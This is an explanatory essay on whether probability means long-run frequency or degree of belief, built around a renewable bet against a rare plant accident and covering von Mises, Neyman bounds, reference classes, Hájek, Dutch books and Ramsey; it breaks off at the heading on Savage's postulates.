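# Probability as Degree of Belief or Long-Run Frequency, and Betting on Rare Harms

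## A bet against a rare loss, and the terms needed to judge it

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 assigned to an event or a statement, such as rain tomorrow, heads on the next toss, or the guilt of a suspect. The mathematics goes back to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged about games of chance in the 1650s, and Andrei Kolmogorov gave it its usual form in 1933. Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about what the number measures. Some take it to be how often an event happens in a long series of cases. Others take it to be how strongly someone believes, or has reason to believe, that the event will happen. The two readings tend to give the same figure for dice and roulette wheels, but they can give different figures for large, rare harms.

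### The bet

An industrial plant has run for 24 years without a serious accident. Its owner offers a bet that can be renewed each year. The bettor receives $50,000 if the year passes without a serious accident and pays $1,000,000 if one happens. Insurers sell contracts with roughly this structure.

The usual way to begin is with the bet's expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. Write p for the probability of an accident during the year. Then:

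expected value = (1 − p) × $50,000 − p × $1,000,000 = $50,000 − p × $1,050,000

Every percentage point of accident probability therefore takes $10,500 off the value of the bet.

| Probability of an accident | Expected value of one year's bet |
|---|---|
| 1% | $39,500 |
| 3% | $18,500 |
| 4% | $8,000 |
| 4.76% | $0 |
| 5% | −$2,500 |
| 10% | −$55,000 |

The expected value is zero at the break-even probability, p = 50/1,050 = 1/21, or about 4.76%. Over 21 years with one accident, the bettor wins $50,000 twenty times and loses $1,000,000 once, so the wins and the loss cancel. The break-even probability depends only on the two payoffs, not on the plant's safety record.

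So the bettor only needs to know whether p is above or below 4.76%. That is easy to tell if the candidates are 1% and 10%, but hard if they are 4% and 5%, which differ by an average of one accident per century. The expected value of $8,000 is also an average. In any single year the bettor either gains $50,000 or loses $1,000,000, and a bettor who does not have $1,000,000 also has to consider the risk of ruin.

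There were no accidents in the 24 years on record, so one candidate for p is the observed frequency, zero. If p is zero, the bet is a sure gain, but by the same arithmetic it would still be a sure gain if the owner raised the penalty to a billion dollars.

### What "the probability of an accident next year" refers to

Forecasts of temperature and rainfall can be checked against a true value. The statistician David Spiegelhalter points out in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, first published in 2024, that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain can't be, because it either rains or it doesn't, and there is no "probability-ometer" to read. The same is true of the plant's 3% chance of an accident next year. At the end of the year, its log will show whether an accident happened, but it won't contain a true probability to compare with the 3%.

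Someone who puts the probability at 3% may mean a long-run frequency, which is the share of cases in a long series in which an event happens. On this reading, 3% means about three accident years in every hundred. Those years could be this plant's own, if it could run that long unchanged, or the years of every plant of the same design, or of every plant in the country. The group of cases to which a single case is assigned is its reference class, and different classes will generally give different frequencies. *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer from Arbital, gives the example of a coin toss, whose reference class might be all other tosses of that coin or all tosses of similar coins.

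The 3% may instead be a person's credence, which is their degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The plant's engineer may have a credence of 1% in an accident next year and a neighbour 10%, without either having made an arithmetic mistake. If they considered only expected value, the engineer would take the bet and the neighbour would refuse it.

The number may instead describe a physical property of the plant, one that depends on its valves, its welds and the habits of its staff. It would then be the same whatever anyone believes and whether or not the plant runs for another hundred years. A probability of this kind is called a chance.

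Chance, credence and frequency can all differ for one plant in one year. Suppose a weld has already cracked and is bound to fail in March. The chance of an accident is then at or near 1. The inspector, who missed the crack, has a credence of 2%, and among plants of this design 3% have an accident in a typical year. Spiegelhalter shows something similar by asking people for the probability of heads before he tosses a coin, then tossing it, looking, covering it and asking again. Most people hesitate and repeat "50–50", although nothing random is left and the number can only describe their ignorance.

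Within degree of belief, philosophers further distinguish a person's confidence in a statement from how strongly the evidence supports it, regardless of who is considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists evidential support separately from personal confidence and physical probability. Some philosophers think that not all three concepts make sense, and some hold that one is basic and the others reduce to it.

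Risk analysts have had the same trouble. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that authors each explain their own usage. Kaplan (1997) told this story to the society's members in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, then turned to "probability". He found that people used the word to mean a frequency, a degree of confidence or a purely mathematical object.

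### The rules that all sides accept

Both interpretations of probability use the same mathematics. Under Kolmogorov's basic axioms, no probability is less than zero; whatever is certain to happen has probability 1; and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. So if the probability of an accident is 4%, the probability of no accident is 96%, which is why the formula for the bet could use 1 − p. The axioms can also be used to find inconsistent estimates. If engineers give 3% to a year in which the first accident is a fire, and 2% to a year in which it is a leak, they must give 5%, not 4%, to a year in which it is one or the other.

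The conditional probability of one event given another is defined as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the second. If a flood occurs in 10% of years, and both a flood and an accident occur in 2%, the probability of an accident given a flood is 20%.

Each camp has its own reason to accept these axioms. Frequencies in any finite series obey them automatically, because shares of a total add up. People's actual beliefs often break them, but defenders of the belief reading answer that rational credences would not. Because both camps accept them, the axioms can't settle the argument. They assign 1 to what is certain and 0 to what is impossible but leave other starting values open, so they allow either 0.1% or 40% as the probability of an accident next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that suitably scaled lengths, areas and volumes also satisfy the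 axioms, so they aren't even specific to probability.

The agreement is incomplete. Kolmogorov's full theory extends the addition rule to infinite lists of events, which Bruno de Finetti, a leading defender of the belief reading, opposed. Frequencies in an infinite series can also violate the extended rule. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, rejects the common claim that one theory covers every interpretation, and would let each subject matter determine its own probability calculus. A bet with two outcomes doesn't need infinite lists, so the three rules above are enough for it.

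### Interpretation and statistical method

"Frequentist" and "Bayesian" each name both a view about what a probability is and a family of statistical procedures, and people often confuse the view with the procedures.

The procedures can be compared using an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014). A student claims she can taste whether milk or tea went into a cup first. The experimenters prepare five cups, tossing a coin to decide the order in each, and she gets all five right. A frequentist, or classical, test starts from the hypothesis that she is guessing. If she is, the probability of five correct answers is 1/32, about 3%. This is below a customary limit of 5%, so the experimenters reject the hypothesis. A Bayesian calculation starts from the prior, which is the set of credences held before the tasting. Suppose the prior is 1/3 that she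 has a skill that gets three cups in four right, and 2/3 that she is guessing. The five correct answers raise the credence that she has the skill from 1/3 to 243/307, or about 79%.

A person's interpretation of probability doesn't determine whether they must use the test or the second calculation. Someone who regards every probability as a credence can still use the test, and value it because in repeated use it will wrongly identify only about 3% of guessers as skilled. And if a survey had found that a third of all students have the skill, the second calculation would use only frequencies, so someone who reads probability as frequency could use it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the match between interpretations and methods "far from exact".

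In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, Gelman (2026) follows the statistician Donald Rubin in describing Bayesian statistics as a framework for producing inferences and frequentist statistics as a framework for evaluating them. A statistician could use both, first using a prior to compute a range for the plant's accident rate, then working out how often ranges computed that way would contain the true rate. The LessWrong forum post *Frequentist vs Bayesian breakdown* separates three disagreements that go by the same name: whether all of a person's expectations should count as probabilities, whether all probabilities are expectations, and which technique to use on a given project. Its writer answers yes to the first, does not much mind about the second, and says that the third depends.

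In the comments under Gelman's post, a reader called Phil asked how a frequentist would find the probability that the next crewed flight around the moon brings everyone back alive. Another reader, Ram, suggested collecting past events, recording their relevant features and whether each succeeded, fitting a logistic regression (a formula that turns features into a predicted probability), checking it, and applying it to the flight. Phil thought that choosing the comparable events was at least as subjective as anything in a Bayesian analysis. A third commenter said the model wasn't frequentist, because there was no physical series of such flights that could have a frequency. Despite these disagreements, all three could have run the same regression and got the same number. The bettor can likewise get a figure for the plant from frequentist methods, as a confidence bound, or from Bayesian ones,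 as an updated prior, but still has to say what that figure describes.

### Calibration

We can check forecasts by comparing degrees of belief with observed frequencies. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives a set of events and how many of those events happen. A forecaster who gives each of 100 events a probability of 10% is well calibrated if about 10 of them happen. If the events are independent, luck could easily explain a count of 7 or 13, but probably not 25.

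The set can include different kinds of events, because they are grouped by the probability the forecaster gave them. It is less clear how different the events may be. A statistics reading group's notes, *what is the chance of an earthquake* (2018), ask whether a forecaster's predictions about earthquakes and hot dog sales should go into the same tally. The notes also distinguish calibration from accuracy. Someone who gives the long-run share of rainy days as the probability of rain, without looking outside, is well calibrated, but someone who looks out of the window is much more accurate.

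Calibration is a property of sets of forecasts. If the engineer gives a 3% chance of an accident next year and no accident happens, that one forecast is neither well nor badly calibrated. Testing the calibration of 3% forecasts would take hundreds of them.

### What makes rare harms hard

Those hundreds seldom exist for a rare harm. Twenty-four years of records can yield an accident share of 0, 1/24 (4.2%), 2/24 (8.3%) and so on. A second accident would move the observed share from just below the break-even probability to far above it. Kaplan gives a laboratory example in which a hundred mice receive a low dose of some substance. If none of them falls ill, the experimenter can rule out high rates of illness but would need thousands of mice to tell one very low rate from another.

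Sometimes the data are even more limited, as at Åknes in Norway, where a slide of up to 100 million cubic metres of rock threatens Geiranger, one of the country's most visited tourist sites. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* re-examines that case to argue that the common practice of interpreting the probabilities of such events as frequencies can go wrong when there is little data.

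A larger loss makes the shortage of cases worse, because it lowers the break-even probability, and lower probabilities take a longer record to tell apart. If the plant's accident cost the bettor $100 million against the same $50,000 prize, the break-even probability would drop to about 0.05%, or one year in 2,001, and 24 years without an accident would do little to show whether the plant's risk was above or below that level.

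The bettor may also get only one try. Kaplan separates situations that repeat from "one shot" cases such as a mission to Mars, and the yearly bet can be either, depending on who takes it. Someone who had accepted it every year since the plant opened would be $1.2 million ahead and could pay for one accident out of the winnings. But if someone started next year and an accident happened within the first twelve months, they would first have to find $1,000,000 and would then need twenty good years to win it back.

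## Probability as long-run frequency

Over enough renewals, the plant owner's bet makes money if accidents happen in fewer than one year in 21. Frequentists hold that the word "probability" refers to a proportion of this kind. The Cambridge logician John Venn developed the view in the nineteenth century from a fact that insurers already relied on, that events nobody can predict individually may still occur in steady proportions. Discussing the proportion of male to female births, he concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The mathematician Richard von Mises gave the view a rigorous form in 1919, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to extend it to single events. All three treated a probability as a property of a series of cases, much as an average height is a property of a population.

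### The case for frequencies

If a probability is a share of cases, people can discover that they were wrong about it. Suppose an engineer claims that plants of a certain design have an accident in 10% of years. Ten such plants running for 24 years give 240 plant-years, so there should be about 24 accidents. If inspectors count only five, either the engineer is wrong or something extremely unlikely has happened.

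Von Mises therefore saw probability theory as a natural science, which starts from observations and returns to them. The statistician Von Bing Yap, in *Why Read “Probability, Statistics and Truth” by Richard von Mises Now* (2022), dislikes the textbook habit of "assigning" probabilities for the same reason. People measure the length of a pipe or the temperature of a mug of coffee as well as they can, rather than assigning it, and Yap thinks the same holds for most probabilities that matter.

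On von Mises's view, the probability of 1/6 for each face of a die is a hypothesis until a long series of throws supports it. Dice can look like a counterexample because most people will give each face 1/6 without throwing the die. Von Mises discussed a similar case, which Yap retells. When asked where the centre of gravity of an unknown cube lies, most people answer that it is probably in the middle. Von Mises thought they were drawing on experience with a great many other cubes, even though the answer seems to come from pure ignorance.

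He also argued that only the frequency definition connects the theorems of probability to actual events. About 96% of all possible sequences of 100 heads and tails contain between 40 and 60 heads. This is a result in counting, and it would still be true if every coin always landed heads. In the summary at the end of his book *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, he applies this point to the laws of large numbers in general. These laws are arithmetic if "probability" means a ratio of possible cases, and they bear on observations only if it means a frequency.

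### The two conditions for a collective

In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises started from an infinite sequence of observations, each recorded as a number. For the plant, the number could be 1 for a year with an accident and 0 for a year without one. He called such a sequence a collective if it met two conditions.

One condition is that the share of 1s must approach a fixed number as the years go by, eventually staying within any given margin of it, however narrow. This number, called the limit, is the probability of an accident within the collective. A single accident in an endless series of years would leave the limit at zero, so a probability of zero does not rule out accidents on this definition.

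The other condition is randomness. If a plant had an accident exactly every 21st year, the share of years with an accident would approach 1/21, and someone who took the bet every year would break even. But a bettor who noticed the pattern could skip every 21st year and never lose. To exclude such sequences, von Mises introduced place selections, which are rules that keep or discard each observation according to its position and the results before it, but not its own result. One of his examples keeps an observation at a prime-numbered position if the previous result was 0, and at any other position if the previous result was 1. In a collective, the observations that any place selection keeps must have the same limiting share as the whole sequence. Von Mises took this condition from the experience of gamblers, who had never found a betting system that worked.

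The randomness condition also allows a bettor to multiply the probabilities for different years. If the probability of an accident year is 3%, the probability of two in a row is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%.

Allowing every conceivable place selection would disqualify every sequence containing both 1s and 0s, because one of the selections would pick out exactly the 1s. Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland proved that this problem disappears if the allowed selections can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alonzo Church then proposed allowing only selections that a mechanical procedure could carry out.

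A real plant may fail the conditions for more ordinary reasons. If an accident damages equipment that stays in service, accidents will be more common in the year after an accident than in other years, so a place selection that picks only years that follow an accident gives a higher frequency. Reichenbach studied the same kind of selections but did not always require the selected observations to have the same probability as the whole series, so a series with such after-effects could still have probabilities. Von Mises instead left it to statisticians to find out whether their data form a collective or can be reduced to several collectives.

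### Why Mr. X has no probability of dying

Von Mises's best-known example comes from life insurance. Among men insured before the age of forty, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium, a fraction of 0.011 died in their forty-first year. Yap reports that von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that one of these men, Mr. X, has a probability of 0.011 of dying in the coming year. Mr. X also belongs to a larger group that includes similar women and, if he is married, to the smaller group of married men. The death rates in those groups may be quite different, and nothing about Mr. X determines which rate is his probability of dying.

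Von Mises argues that narrowing the group to people more and more like Mr. X does not help, because the narrowing ends only when Mr. X is the one person left, and a group of one has a death rate of either 0 or 1. A blog commentary on the book's first chapter, *von Mises* (2014), objects that a description remains general even if only one living person fits it. Any number of people could be married, forty years old and in Mr. X's state of health, so on this view only a shortage of data stops statisticians from narrowing further.

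In the 1940 lecture, von Mises also declined to give a probability that Napoleon was a historical person rather than a solar myth, because the question concerns an isolated fact. He compared "probability" with "energy", which physicists define more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and nobody thinks the physicists' definition is worse for that.

He would have to reject the bettor's question in the same way. He could discuss the share of losses in a long series of similar bets, but he would say that neither an accident at this plant next year nor the next throw of a die has a probability. Yap accepts this consequence. A patient who hears of a 60% probability of developing diabetes within five years has learned something about a group, and in Yap's opinion should be told which group. That is honest, but the patient still has to decide about one case. Some later philosophers wanted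 a probability for the single case and treated it as a propensity of the physical set-up.

### Judging a rule by how often it fails

Nobody can observe an infinite series, so a frequentist needs some way to draw conclusions from a finite one. Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, developed an approach in the 1930s. He asked how often the method that produced a conclusion would be right in repeated use, instead of giving a probability to the conclusion itself.

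Von Mises explained the idea with urns. Someone picks an urn with unknown contents, draws a number from it, and uses the number to state limits for the contents. Neyman showed how to choose the limits so that these statements are right in a fixed share of trials, such as 90%, regardless of the mix of urns available or how the person picks them.

The 90% need not apply to any particular statement. In another of von Mises's examples, someone draws a number x at random between 0 and an unknown ceiling, which is at most 1. The statement "the ceiling lies between x and 10x" is right in 90% of draws. But if x is 0.3, the ceiling is certain to lie between 0.3 and 3. All the errors come from draws below 0.1.

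For a plant without accidents, Neyman's approach takes only a few lines of algebra. Assume that every year has the same accident probability p and that the years are independent. The probability of n safe years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true p is higher than this bound, a record of n safe years will occur less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

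| Safe years | Upper bound | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 62 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Patients in a drug trial, or miles in a road test of driverless cars, can take the place of years.

So the plant's 24 safe years give an upper bound of 11.7%, far above the break-even probability of 4.76%. A plant with exactly the break-even probability would go 24 years without an accident 31% of the time. The record is good evidence against an accident rate of 20% but very weak evidence against one of 5%.

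### What a 62-year rule guarantees

A cautious bettor could decide to bet only when the upper bound is below 4.76%. At the break-even probability, the chance of 61 safe years in a row is 5.1%, and the chance of 62 is 4.9%. The rule therefore requires 62 safe years, so the bettor should decline to bet on this plant for another 38 years.

The rule is guaranteed to accept no more than 5% of the plants where the bet is unfavourable, meaning those with an accident rate of 4.76% or more. It accepts worse plants even less often. A plant with an accident rate of 10% has about one chance in 700 of reaching 62 safe years. None of this requires the bettor to have a prior.

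But the rule does not guarantee that 95% of the accepted bets are good ones. Suppose owners offer bets on 1,000 plants, of which 900 have an accident rate of 5% and 100 have a rate of 1%. About 37 of the 900 and 54 of the 100 will reach 62 safe years. The bettor accepts those 91 bets, and 37 of them, or about four in ten, are unfavourable. If all 1,000 plants had a rate of 5%, every accepted bet would be unfavourable, even though the rule's guarantee would still hold.

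The bound also isn't the probability of an accident. After 24 safe years, it is 11.7% whether a plant's annual accident rate is 0.1% or 8%.

Caution also costs money if the plant's accident rate is really 1%. Each year's bet is then worth $39,500 on average, so refusing it for 38 years gives up about $1.5 million. Even at that rate, the plant has only a 54% chance of completing 62 safe years from its opening. The count has to start at the opening, because a bettor who restarted it after each accident would eventually accept every plant, even one with an accident rate of 10%. Any plant that runs long enough will have 62 safe years in a row at some point.

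Venn raised a difficulty for the assumption of a constant p. Coins land heads about as often as they ever did, but most proportions in nature and society change over time. He gave smallpox deaths and witchcraft accusations as examples, and warned that statistics could be too extensive as well as too few, since old cases may describe conditions that no longer hold. A plant may replace most of its equipment and all of its staff over 62 years, so by the time its record is long enough for the rule, much of that record may describe what is in effect a different plant.

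### The choice of reference class

The bettor can get more data without waiting by counting other plants, but each plant belongs to many classes. Suppose the records are as follows, with each upper bound calculated using the same 5% principle.

| Reference class | Accidents | Plant-years | Frequency | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industrial plants | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Plants storing the same chemical | 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 4% |
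| Those of the same design | 6 | 100 | 6% | 11.5% |
| This plant | 0 | 24 | 0% | 11.7% |

By frequency alone, the bet is favourable in every class except plants of the same design. A bettor who requires an upper bound below 4.76% would accept the bet based on either of the two larger classes and refuse it based on either of the two smaller ones. Even if all the figures in the table are correct, they don't determine whether to accept the bet.

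Venn described the same problem with an imaginary John Smith, aged thirty, who lives in India and has cancer. Of men aged thirty, 98 in 100 survive another year. Venn supposed that the figure was 90 in 100 for residents of India and 20 in 100 for men with cancer. John Smith belongs to all three classes. Venn recommended including as many of Smith's characteristics as possible while keeping enough cases for a stable figure. He would widen the class only while the gain in numbers outweighed the loss in resemblance. Reichenbach similarly advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

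For common events this often works, because even narrow classes contain thousands of cases. For a rare harm, the classes with enough accidents to estimate a frequency are wide and mixed. In the table, the answer depends on whether 100 plant-years with six accidents count as reliable statistics. Reichenbach's advice leads to 6% and a refusal if they do, and to 3% and an acceptance if they don't. The advice also gives no answer when classes overlap without one containing the other. The plant may stand on a flood plain, where 7% of plants have an accident in a typical year, and also have its own fire brigade, like a group of plants where the figure is 2%. If no other plant has both features, no frequency exists for the combination.

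Frequentists can reply that rival interpretations also require choosing a reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions arguments that versions of the reference class problem arise for those interpretations. Still, the problem is worse for frequentists, because in their view there is no probability until someone has chosen the class.

### Hájek's arguments

Alan Hájek, the philosopher who wrote that encyclopedia entry, has published the most extensive attack on frequentism. His 1997 paper argues against finite frequentism, which defines an outcome's probability as the share of actual cases in a finite class where it occurs. His 2009 paper argues against hypothetical frequentism, which uses the limit this share would approach if the series of cases went on forever.

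Several arguments against the finite version start from the idea that frequencies can mislead. A fair coin may land heads in nine tosses out of ten, but if probability is the observed share, this coin's probability of heads is 0.9 and nobody has been misled. The finite version also implies that a coin nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads, though it has a diameter whether or not anyone measures it. On this view, a coin tossed once has a probability of heads of 0 or 1, and every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased by definition. Pruss (2012) points out in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments* that finite shares are always ratios of whole numbers, while quantum physics allows irrational probabilities.

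Finite frequentism also yields probabilities where there seem to be none. Hájek considers a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that Hájek has a probability of 1/2 of being under seven feet tall.

For a bettor, the most damaging objection to the frequency view is that frequencies can mislead. If the reference class is this plant's own years of operation, the probability of an accident is zero after 24 safe years. An accident in the 25th year would raise it to 4%, even though zero was the correct figure the year before.

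Hypothetical frequentism avoids this, because the 24 years are only the beginning of an imagined endless series. Hájek doubts that there is any fact about how such a series would go. The plant would have to run forever without wearing out, perhaps in violation of the laws of physics. Richard Jeffrey had already called this kind of endless sequence a "metaphysical conceit" in *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992).

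The long-run frequency can also depend on the order of the cases. As one counts upwards through the whole numbers, the share that are even approaches 1/2. But if one lists the same numbers as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the share approaches 1/4. Time provides a natural order for one plant's years. For a whole class of plants, one could order the cases by date, location or plant age, and in an infinite series these orders could give different limits.

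The remaining argument is that any finite record is compatible with any limit. After 24 safe years, or 24 million, the share of accident years could still approach 90%. Pruss tries to defend a frequentism based on infinite series against some of Hájek's arguments, but he considers fourteen of the fifteen arguments in the 2009 paper strong against the standard version.

### Idealisation and Reichenbach's wagers

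Von Mises answered the complaint about infinity decades before Hájek wrote. He said in the 1940 lecture that every straight line anyone has seen is finite, yet geometry uses infinite lines and would have no concept of parallels without them. A 2022 reply to Hájek, *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, likewise treats hypothetical frequencies as approximations. Venn had already acknowledged that speaking of a limit means replacing the real series, which drifts, with an imaginary one that stays steady.

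This answers the worry about plants that run for ever, but it helps less with the problem of evidence. A bettor cannot measure how far a 24-year record departs from its limit, as a carpenter can measure how far the edge of a table departs from a straight line. The bettor can only say that large departures are improbable. A frequentist has to interpret "improbable" as another frequency, in a series of such records. Neyman's bounds have this form. The interpretation is consistent, but each step refers to another series that nobody has observed in full.

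Reichenbach tried to show that it is reasonable to estimate long-run frequencies from finite records. His policy was to take the share observed so far as an estimate of the limit and to correct it as more cases come in. No policy could succeed if the series has no limit, but if it has one, this policy will eventually come as close to it as anyone likes. The usual objection is that infinitely many other policies also succeed eventually. For example, someone who added 50 percentage points to the observed share for the first million years and then stopped would arrive at the same limit.

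The policy also works badly early in a series of rare harms, because after 24 years without an accident it gives an estimated accident rate of zero. Reichenbach regarded such a first estimate as blind and would correct it with records from other series, in this case other plants. Deciding which plants to count means choosing a reference class again.

Reichenbach agreed with von Mises that a probability belongs to a series, but he also explained how people can act on a single case. They can treat the statement "there will be no accident next year" as a wager, as someone backs a horse without claiming to know that it will win. The frequency in the chosen class measures how good the wager is, and Reichenbach called this its weight. In his view, when people speak of the probability of a single event, they are using a word that strictly applies to the series.

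The owner's bet makes money on average if the weight of "no accident" is above 95.24%, which is 100% minus the break-even probability of an accident. By Reichenbach's reasoning, the bet is worth taking if the bettor uses the plants that store the same chemical, where the weight is 97%, but not if the bettor uses plants of the same design, where it is 94%.

The justification for acting on these weights is that someone who does so repeatedly will do well overall. The wagers can include the bettor's other contracts, investments and even medical decisions, not only bets about one plant, as long as there are many and no single one dominates the total. Reichenbach's answer is therefore a good one for an insurer with thousands of policies. It is weaker for a bettor with $1,000,000 in savings, because an accident in the first year would end the series of wagers that was supposed to justify the first.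 Charles Peirce had already raised this difficulty using a single draw from a pack of cards.

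## Probability as degree of belief

On the frequency view, a bettor has to take the probability of an accident in one year at one plant from a series of other cases. If a probability is a degree of belief, the bettor doesn't need the series. It makes sense to ask how confident someone is that the plant will have no accident next year, or that Napoleon existed. But people can believe what they like, so it isn't obvious why their beliefs should obey the axioms of probability, or why 24 years without an accident should change them.

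Most of the answers go back to three people. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, independently reached similar conclusions at about the same time. The American statistician Leonard Savage turned the idea into a full theory of decision in 1954.

### A probability as a fair price

In *Probabilism* (1989), the English translation of an essay from 1931, de Finetti says that people call an event more or less probable according to how surprised they would be if it did not happen. He used bets to turn this feeling into a number. In *La prévision* (1937), he defined a person's probability for an event as the number p at which that person would exchange a sum pS for the right to receive S if the event happens. S can be negative, so the person must be as willing to sell at this price as to buy.

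Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the plant has an accident next year and nothing otherwise. Someone who would either buy or sell the ticket at $3 has a credence of 3% in an accident. The physicist D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability*, points out that having to accept either side gives people a reason to name the price they think is fair. A person who says $10 in the hope of selling at a high price may have to buy at $10 instead.

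The owner's bet also amounts to buying a ticket on "accident" from the bettor for $50,000. If an accident happens, the ticket pays $1,050,000, so the bettor loses $1,000,000 overall. The price is 4.76% of the payout, which is also the break-even probability. Someone whose fair price for the ticket is below $50,000 should sell it.

### Dutch books

Suppose someone is willing to sell a $100 ticket on "accident" for $3 and a $100 ticket on "no accident" for $95. A bookmaker buys both for $98. One ticket has to win, so the seller pays out $100 and loses $2 whether or not there is an accident. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book. If the same person valued each ticket at $51, the bookmaker would sell them the pair for $102, and they would again lose $2 because the pair always pays $100.

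The same kind of argument applies to the addition rule. The engineers in the earlier example give 3% to a fire as the first accident and 2% to a leak, but only 4% to one or the other. A bookmaker sells them $100 tickets on the fire and the leak for $5 in total, and buys from them a $100 ticket on "fire or leak" for $4. If the first accident is a fire or a leak, the engineers collect $100 and owe the bookmaker $100, and otherwise no ticket pays out, so in every case they lose the $1 difference between what they paid and what they received for the tickets.

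Anyone whose prices break the axioms is open to a Dutch book. This is a good reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them prevents one. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that it does: if a person's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* derives this converse theorem from expected values. By the person's own credences, every bet at a fair price has an expected value of zero, and so does every combination of such bets. A combination that guaranteed a loss would have an expected value below zero, so none exists.

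De Finetti called credences coherent if they are safe from Dutch books. Prices of $3 and $97 are coherent, but so are $40 and $60. De Finetti accepted this and gave a more extreme example, in which a numerologist expects the numbers 7 and 39 to come up in a lottery and gives them probabilities of 9/10 and 8/10. To be consistent, he must give a probability of at least 7/10 to both coming up, because the probability that at least one misses can't exceed 1/10 plus 2/10. If he does, he is reasoning as correctly as someone who treats all the numbers alike. De Finetti agreed that the man was crazy, but compared him to someone who finds castor oil the most delicious drink in the world, who has dreadful taste but isn't making an error. Many other philosophers dispute de Finetti's view that no experience can prove a person's probability right or wrong.

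### What the argument proves

The person with prices of $3 and $95 can decline to bet with the bookmaker. The same prices can also guarantee a profit if a careless bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $98, because the two tickets together pay $100. Hájek calls this mirror image of a Dutch book a "Czech book". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that two bets can be acceptable separately but not together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either bet but not $4 on both.

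A common reply is that the loss of money only illustrates an inconsistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly $100, yet the seller sells them for $98. Ramsey said of anyone in this position that "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". This answers the objection that the seller could walk away, because the two valuations conflict even if no bookmaker ever offers to buy the tickets.

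The reply still assumes that a person with a credence of 3% must regard $3 as a fair price for a $100 ticket. The philosopher Brian Hedden has pointed out that this assumption contains part of the conclusion. Suppose the seller's credences are 3% in "accident" and 95% in "no accident". Selling the "accident" ticket for $3 then has an expected value of 95% × $3 − 3% × $97, which is a loss of six cents. Given the 3% credence in "accident", the price is fair only if the seller's credence in "no accident" is 97%. The argument therefore works best on people who already accept that credences in an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and it then gives them a reason to follow the other axioms.

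### When prices and beliefs differ

A person may have no fair price for a ticket. The neighbour might buy the accident ticket at $1 and sell it at $8 but do neither at any price in between. Some philosophers think such a person has a range of credences instead of a single one. Other people may refuse to bet on accidents at all.

The size of the stakes also matters. Someone with savings of $1,000,000 and a credence of 1% in an accident might well refuse the owner's bet because losing everything would be much worse than missing out on $50,000. An observer who took the refusal as a measure of belief would conclude that the person's credence was above 4.76%. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not think carefully about trifles. A bet can also affect the event itself, because an engineer who has sold tickets on an accident has a new reason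 to check the valves.

De Finetti later worried that someone facing a bookmaker has a motive to hide their real opinion. He came to prefer measuring credences with a scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues from this change that de Finetti always meant bets to measure an opinion the person already had, not to define probability, even though he called the fair price an "operational definition". On that reading, a price distorted by high stakes is a bad measurement of a credence, not evidence against the concept of credence.

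Ramsey's method measured first how much the outcomes mattered to a person. He began with something the person doesn't care about in itself, such as the toss of a coin. If she is indifferent between getting the better of two prizes on heads and getting it on tails, her credence in heads is 1/2. With such a coin, Ramsey could find outcomes that lay halfway between two others in her preferences, and so build a scale of utility, meaning how much she values each outcome. Suppose now that she is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X is true and C if it is not. Writing u for utility, her credence in X is:

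credence in X = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

In the owner's bet, A is refusing, B is winning $50,000, C is losing $1,000,000 and X is "no accident". If a bettor is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and the loss is 20 times as bad for her as the win is good, matching the ratio of the dollar amounts, her credence in "no accident" is 20/21, which leaves 4.76% for an accident. If the loss is 49 times as bad, her credence is 49/50, which leaves 2%. The formula separates what she believes from how much she fears the loss.

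Ramsey showed that credences found in this way obey the axioms if the person has enough preferences and they are consistent with one another. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, he stopped presenting credences as a description of psychology and instead treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Expected utility is expected value with utilities in place of dollars.

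### Savage's postulates

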